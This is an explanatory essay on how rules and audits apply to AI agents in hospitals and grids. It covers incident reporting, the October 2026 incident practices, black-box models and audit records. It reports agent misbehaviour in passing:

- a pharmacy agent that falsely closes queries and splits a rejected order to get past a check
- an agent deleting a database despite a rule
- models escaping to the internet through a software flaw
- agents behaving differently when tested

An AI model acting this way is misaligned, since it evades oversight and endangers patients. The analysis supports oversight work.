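The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so most binding duties come from rules for particular sectors. The Food and Drug Administration's reporting rule generally gives a device manufacturer 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to both the agency and the manufacturer, and the same time to report a serious injury to the manufacturer.

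These duties apply only if the pharmacy agent is a device. A 2016 law excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. An agent that only drafts orders might qualify, but one that also sends them has a weaker case. The pharmacist's review could therefore help exempt the agent from device law, even though pharmacists miss many errors in experiments.

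The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets mandatory standards for computers whose failure or misuse could affect the power grid within 15 minutes. At the more important sites, operators must generally keep security logs for 90 days and must report a serious cyber incident within an hour of identifying it. The logs cover events such as logins and malicious code, but not an agent's reasons for an action. The standards would usually not cover an agent that drafts maintenance plans on the office network.

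A broader reporting rule under a 2022 law would give critical infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November. If a pharmacy agent hallucinated and drafted a dangerous order, the rule would probably not require a report, because nobody had compromised a computer.

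### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The document's title uses the term "super intelligence", which is now the US government's official term for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

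National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection, because those count as instructed.

In the pharmacy, the definition would cover an agent that closed queries in breach of an explicit rule, but not one that closed them because of a planted letter. It would probably also exclude the invented 70 kg figure, because the agent did not bypass any control. An investigator may therefore have to establish the cause of an event before knowing whether it counts as a control incident.

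The practices are more specific about evidence than the AI Act is. They call for tamper-resistant, timestamped logs that let an investigator reconstruct the agent's tool calls and reasoning. They also call for keeping rejected tool calls and copies of the model where an investigation needs them. In the pharmacy, the rejected calls would include the 600 mg order that the agent later split in two. The practices also advise investigators to have people verify key facts and to cross-check those facts with models from a different family.

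### Developers and the people harmed

Mitiga's co-founder objects in TechRadar that the practices are written for the laboratories and neglect the organisations their agents harm. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He adds that the monitoring practices leave out accounts and access tokens, which are often a victim's best evidence.

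The objection is partly fair. Under the practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. The document also states that it may apply to organisations that deploy such agents. But because the practices are voluntary, victims can't enforce them, and they can't request transcripts of an attack they don't know about.

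NIST's plans would answer more of the criticism. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to revise its main incident-response guide and is considering a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. That section could cover a hospital agent that hallucinates a weight. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that NIST workshop participants also wanted contracts to state more clearly when suppliers must notify customers of incidents. For now, a hospital has to negotiate such terms itself.

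### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

Two sets of international guidance, one on AI in operational technology and one on AI agents, are also voluntary. The first recommends measures such as keeping a person involved in critical decisions and building in fail-safe mechanisms (NSA, 2025). CISA, NSA, the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre published it with the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026) announced the second on 1 May 2026. The same agencies signed it, except the FBI and the German and Dutch agencies. In its notice, NSA says only that organisations "are encouraged" to review the guidance and adopt its measures.

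Voluntary guidance can still affect a lawsuit. National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. A patient's lawyer could use the May guidance the same way, for instance by asking why the hospital gave its agent broad access to records when six national agencies had advised against it. The court would be free to disagree with the agencies.

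| Rules | Binding? | How they reach agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from the postponed dates | By interpretation, as "AI systems" |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national law | By interpretation, as software |
| US device reporting rule | Yes | By interpretation, if the agent is a device |
| US grid standards | Yes | By interpretation, if the agent runs on covered equipment |
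| December 2025 guidance | No | Addresses AI in operational technology, including agents |
| May 2026 guidance | No | Names agents |
| October 2026 practices | No | Name agents |

None of the binding rules in the table was written specifically for agents, so it can be hard to tell who owes a duty. For example, the hospital might buy a general office agent and connect it to the dispensing system. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The hospital might then have to build the logging and report incidents as if it had developed the agent, while the company that trained the model holds much of the evidence.

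## Whether agents that cannot be audited should be barred from safety-critical work

The EU's logging duties for medical AI don't apply until August 2028, and most guidance on agents is voluntary. Many hospitals and utilities therefore have to decide for themselves whether to use an agent that leaves too little evidence for anyone to reconstruct its actions and judge them. The argument for refusing runs as follows:

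1. Anyone who exposes others to a risk of serious harm must be able to answer for that harm and learn from it.
2. To do so, they have to reconstruct what happened.
3. Nobody can reconstruct what an unauditable agent did.
4. So nobody should use such an agent where its mistakes can cause serious harm.

Nian and colleagues defend one step in the argument for a ban when they claim that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They want developers to treat auditability as a basic design requirement, but they don't call for a ban. Justifying a ban also requires the claim that accountability is worth giving up whatever good the agent would do.

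### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine seems to be a counterexample to the duty to answer for risks. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise patients' moods. Nobody is certain how it works, but doctors accept it because trials show a benefit. Convincing explanations, meanwhile, have misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong.

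If patients may take a drug that nobody can explain, it seems inconsistent to refuse them an agent for that reason. Human professionals may also be less reliable than they seem. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the bioethicist London observes that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods.

The best-known reply is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She argues that people often accept black boxes because they wrongly assume a simpler model must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

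One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Longer forms also give staff more chances to make typing errors. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

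An understandable model can be more accurate, because people can see what is wrong with it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But when Rudin and her team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

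Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally good interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a stricter rule, under which anyone deploying a black box must first prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Under that rule, black boxes would rarely, if ever, make high-stakes decisions. Rudin also offers a weaker version, which would require companies that sell black boxes to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

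In the pharmacy, any of these rules would favour ordinary software for calculating a dose from a patient's weight. They would have less effect on reading a specialist's letter, where no simple model is likely to match a language model. Rudin wrote before language-model agents came into use, and her strongest evidence concerns tables of data. She accepts that some tasks might require a black box, though she had not found such a task, and that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work.

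However, an audit needs a record of what a system did, not an explanation of how it works. A lithium patient's chart shows who prescribed the drug, the dose, the dates and her blood levels. Researchers could not have tested lithium without such records. The lithium example is therefore a good argument against banning every agent that nobody can explain, but it does little to justify allowing agents that leave no record.

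### Learning from statistics instead of single cases

A hospital might learn as much by counting bad outcomes as by investigating each one. If dangerous orders fall by half after it changes a rule, the change probably helped, even if nobody has investigated any of the orders. Some harms are visible only in statistics. If an agent's doses of a blood thinner are slightly too high, and the share of patients who bleed rises from 1% to 2%, each case looks like bad luck on its own.

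But statistics are slow to show a change in the rate of rare events. Suppose an update doubles an agent's rate of dangerous orders from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. At 1,000 orders a day, the expected number in 30 days rises from three to six. Monthly counts vary by chance, so a hospital that wants false alarms in fewer than 5% of normal months must wait for seven dangerous orders in a month before raising the alarm. At the doubled rate, the chance of reaching seven in a given month is only 39%. An investigator who could reconstruct the first dangerous order might find the cause within days.

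A model can also get good test results for a bad reason. Rudin describes a neural network for medical images that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on X-rays from portable machines. Such a model can score well at the hospital that supplied its training data and fail at one that labels its images differently.

Reconstruction, then, is very useful for learning but not always necessary. It is harder to do without when someone has to answer to a particular patient. The 42 kg woman who received 465 mg would not learn from an error rate whether the nurse, the agent or the pharmacist had caused her overdose. Even to calculate the agent's error rate, a hospital needs records of which orders came from the agent and from which version.

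### People's accounts are unreliable too

Pharmacists can't always say accurately why they approved an order. They may forget, or sincerely give a reason that occurred to them only afterwards. An agent's stated reasoning also often omits the real cause of its decision, so barring only the agent may seem unfair.

An explanation can fit a system's decisions and still be wrong about how the system made them. Journalists at ProPublica built a model to explain COMPAS's scores that relied partly on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model based on race can match many of the scores even if COMPAS computes them differently.

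Hospitals require signatures, prescriptions and stock counts rather than relying on pharmacists' memories alone, and would not let a pharmacist dispense morphine without recording it. An agent that cannot be audited should therefore be compared with a pharmacist who refuses to sign for anything, whom few hospitals would employ.

With good records, an agent may be easier to investigate than a person. An investigator can rerun the same order with and without the dietitian's letter to see whether the letter changed the result, whereas a pharmacist who has already seen the order can't review it again without remembering it. An investigator can't run this test on an unauditable agent, because its inputs weren't stored.

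Few agents are completely unauditable. The dispensing system may have logged an order even if the agent's software logged nothing. A sensible ban would therefore specify what records must show, such as who approved the order and which weight the agent used, rather than sort agents into auditable and unauditable.

### The cost of waiting

The most serious objection to a ban is that if an agent prevents deaths, more patients will die if it is kept out of hospitals. The strength of this objection depends partly on why the agent lacks an audit record. Usually the developer could add one, since logging is ordinary software and slows the agent only slightly. If a supplier needs three months to add a proper log, a ban delays the agent's benefit by three months, but it also gives the supplier a reason to do the work. Rudin makes a similar point about black boxes, whose sellers can profit from a complicated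 model without suffering when one of its predictions is wrong.

The objection to barring agents that cannot be audited is stronger if a record would arrive too late or if keeping one would make the agent perform much worse. In an emergency with no trained staff available, an agent with a poor log may be better than no help.

Some work also happens too fast for people to review. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes agents as a potentially powerful "force multiplier" for cyber defenders, who may have only seconds to respond to an attack. However, CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly controls equipment in industrial plants, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise limiting such control unless a person is involved.

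The need for speed is a reason to let an agent act without human approval, but not without keeping a record. A valve that closes automatically when the pressure gets too high acts without approval, and engineers can still read its log the next day.

### Three positions

The agencies' advice comes closest to a ban. In their December 2025 guidance for industrial plants, CISA and its partners state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners advised organisations in any sector to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

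The December advice is based mainly on reliability, since language models can hallucinate and give operators false information. The agencies list the difficulty of explaining and auditing AI decisions as a separate risk. The advice would therefore still exclude a language model with perfect records from safety decisions, and it doesn't show that the agencies accept the argument from auditability. They also allow other uses of AI in plants, such as maintenance forecasts.

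The exclusion of agents that cannot be audited may be temporary. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature".

Graded autonomy means giving an agent more freedom as evidence about it grows. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". In the pharmacy, the agent might first suggest doses, then draft orders, and later send routine ones without approval. The directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that organisations should also reduce an agent's autonomy after failures, and that people rather than the agent should decide when an action needs approval.

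The same agencies thus recommend both keeping agents to low-risk tasks and increasing their autonomy. These recommendations are consistent if, for now, agents gain autonomy only within low-risk work, but the agencies don't specify what evidence would justify moving an agent to riskier work. They also say current evaluation methods are so limited that reliably validating agents' security is "nearly impossible". An organisation that gives an agent more autonomy based on such tests may be relying on evidence that the agencies themselves distrust.

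Supporters of judging agents by measured patient outcomes alone want a trial against current practice for each use, and continued measurement afterwards. They argue that choosing a less accurate system because people can understand or reconstruct its decisions means accepting avoidable deaths. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) objects that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive or false negative may be too many. But the same standard would exclude human pharmacists, who make errors every week.

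Deciding which outcomes to count is a harder problem. In a fictional example from CISA and its partners, a company considering AI to predict generator failures defines success as 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. None of these targets covers injuries, so the system could meet all three while making the plant more dangerous.

### Two invented agents

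Suppose a hospital's pharmacists, working without an agent, handle 1,000 orders a day and let a dangerous one reach a patient once in every 5,000 orders, or 73 times a year. Two suppliers each offer an agent to do this work instead. In a large trial, the first agent halves the rate to one in 10,000, or about 37 a year, but it keeps no usable record of what it read or did. The second keeps perfect records but lets through a dangerous order once in every 2,500, or 146 times a year.

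| Position | Better results, no usable record | Perfect records, worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Refuse it | Passes the auditability test, but the agencies' advice still rules it out |
| Graded autonomy | Let it suggest doses, and add records before going further | Keep it in testing, and use its records to find the errors |
| Outcomes alone | Use it | Refuse it |

The agent with worse results has perfect records, but they don't justify 73 extra dangerous orders a year, so auditability is at most a minimum requirement. The records do make the agent easier to improve, because its developer can examine each error found in testing.

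The case of the agent with better results is harder to decide. Refusing it for a year would allow about 37 dangerous orders that it would have prevented. If the supplier can add a proper record in three months, refusing it until then would allow about nine. Letting it only suggest doses might keep some of the benefit, but a pharmacist who checks every suggestion may reject some good ones.

The trial result also applies only to the version tested, and an update that doubled the error rate would eliminate the agent's advantage over the pharmacists. Supporters of judging agents by outcomes would have to stop updating the agent or test every new version.

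Several facts could bring the positions closer together. If the supplier could add the record within weeks, even many people who would judge the agent by its outcomes would probably wait. If adding it were impossible and the agent prevented hundreds of deaths a year, excluding the agent would be much harder to defend. It also matters whether the agent's errors are separate accidents or could come from one fault that affects many patients, because a hospital can't stop such a fault from causing more errors if it can't trace the first one.

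A moral disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. With the agent, about 37 patients a year would receive a dangerous order that nobody could explain. Without it, 73 would receive a dangerous order, but the hospital could investigate each case. Someone who cares only about the number of people harmed would choose the agent, while someone who thinks a hospital owes injured patients an explanation may hesitate. The second person would perhaps not hesitate if the number without the agent were 7,300 instead of 73.

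### Audits that exist only on paper

The case for requiring records depends on somebody using them. Suppose an auditor confirms that the pharmacy has a policy on doubtful orders, a complete log and a named supervisor. The auditor does not test whether these controls work, so the pharmacy passes even though its agent falsely closes four of its 40 queries every day.

An audit for false closures can be quick. If one closure in ten is false, an auditor who compares 30 randomly chosen closures with the messaging system's own log has a 96% chance of finding at least one false one.

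Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", on which developers would report how far their system meets each of the five conditions for an audit verdict, and what happens if its logs are missing.

In their sample card for Aegis, their own checking program, they disclose that Aegis doesn't cover delegation between agents and can't recover lost logs. Such a card would help a hospital compare products, but the developer fills it in, and even a truthful card doesn't show that anyone reads the log.

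Nian and colleagues also define a measure of how long it takes to determine that a violation has occurred. They treat it as a diagnostic rather than a condition of auditability, so a system can count as auditable even if its operator takes weeks to discover a violation, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. A hospital that wants to use its records to prevent harm should set a limit on this delay and test whether it can meet that limit by planting false closures in a copy of the log.

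Written controls can change what an agent does, but the agent can still break them. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, one extra instruction greatly reduced false answers, but PocketOS's agent deleted a database despite a written rule. Technical barriers can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that OpenAI's models reached the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software inside the company.

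Audits affect agents and people differently. A pharmacist may take more care because she expects an inspection next week. An audit report changes an agent's behaviour only if someone responds by changing the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions. However, signs of a test can change an agent's behaviour, and ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Auditors therefore need to examine ordinary runs as well as special tests.

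The hospital can measure whether its audits help by counting false closures before and after it acts on the findings. If they fall from four a day to one, the records have helped to protect patients. If the number stays at four because nobody changes anything, the hospital can still explain an overdose to the patient, but it has not learned from it.
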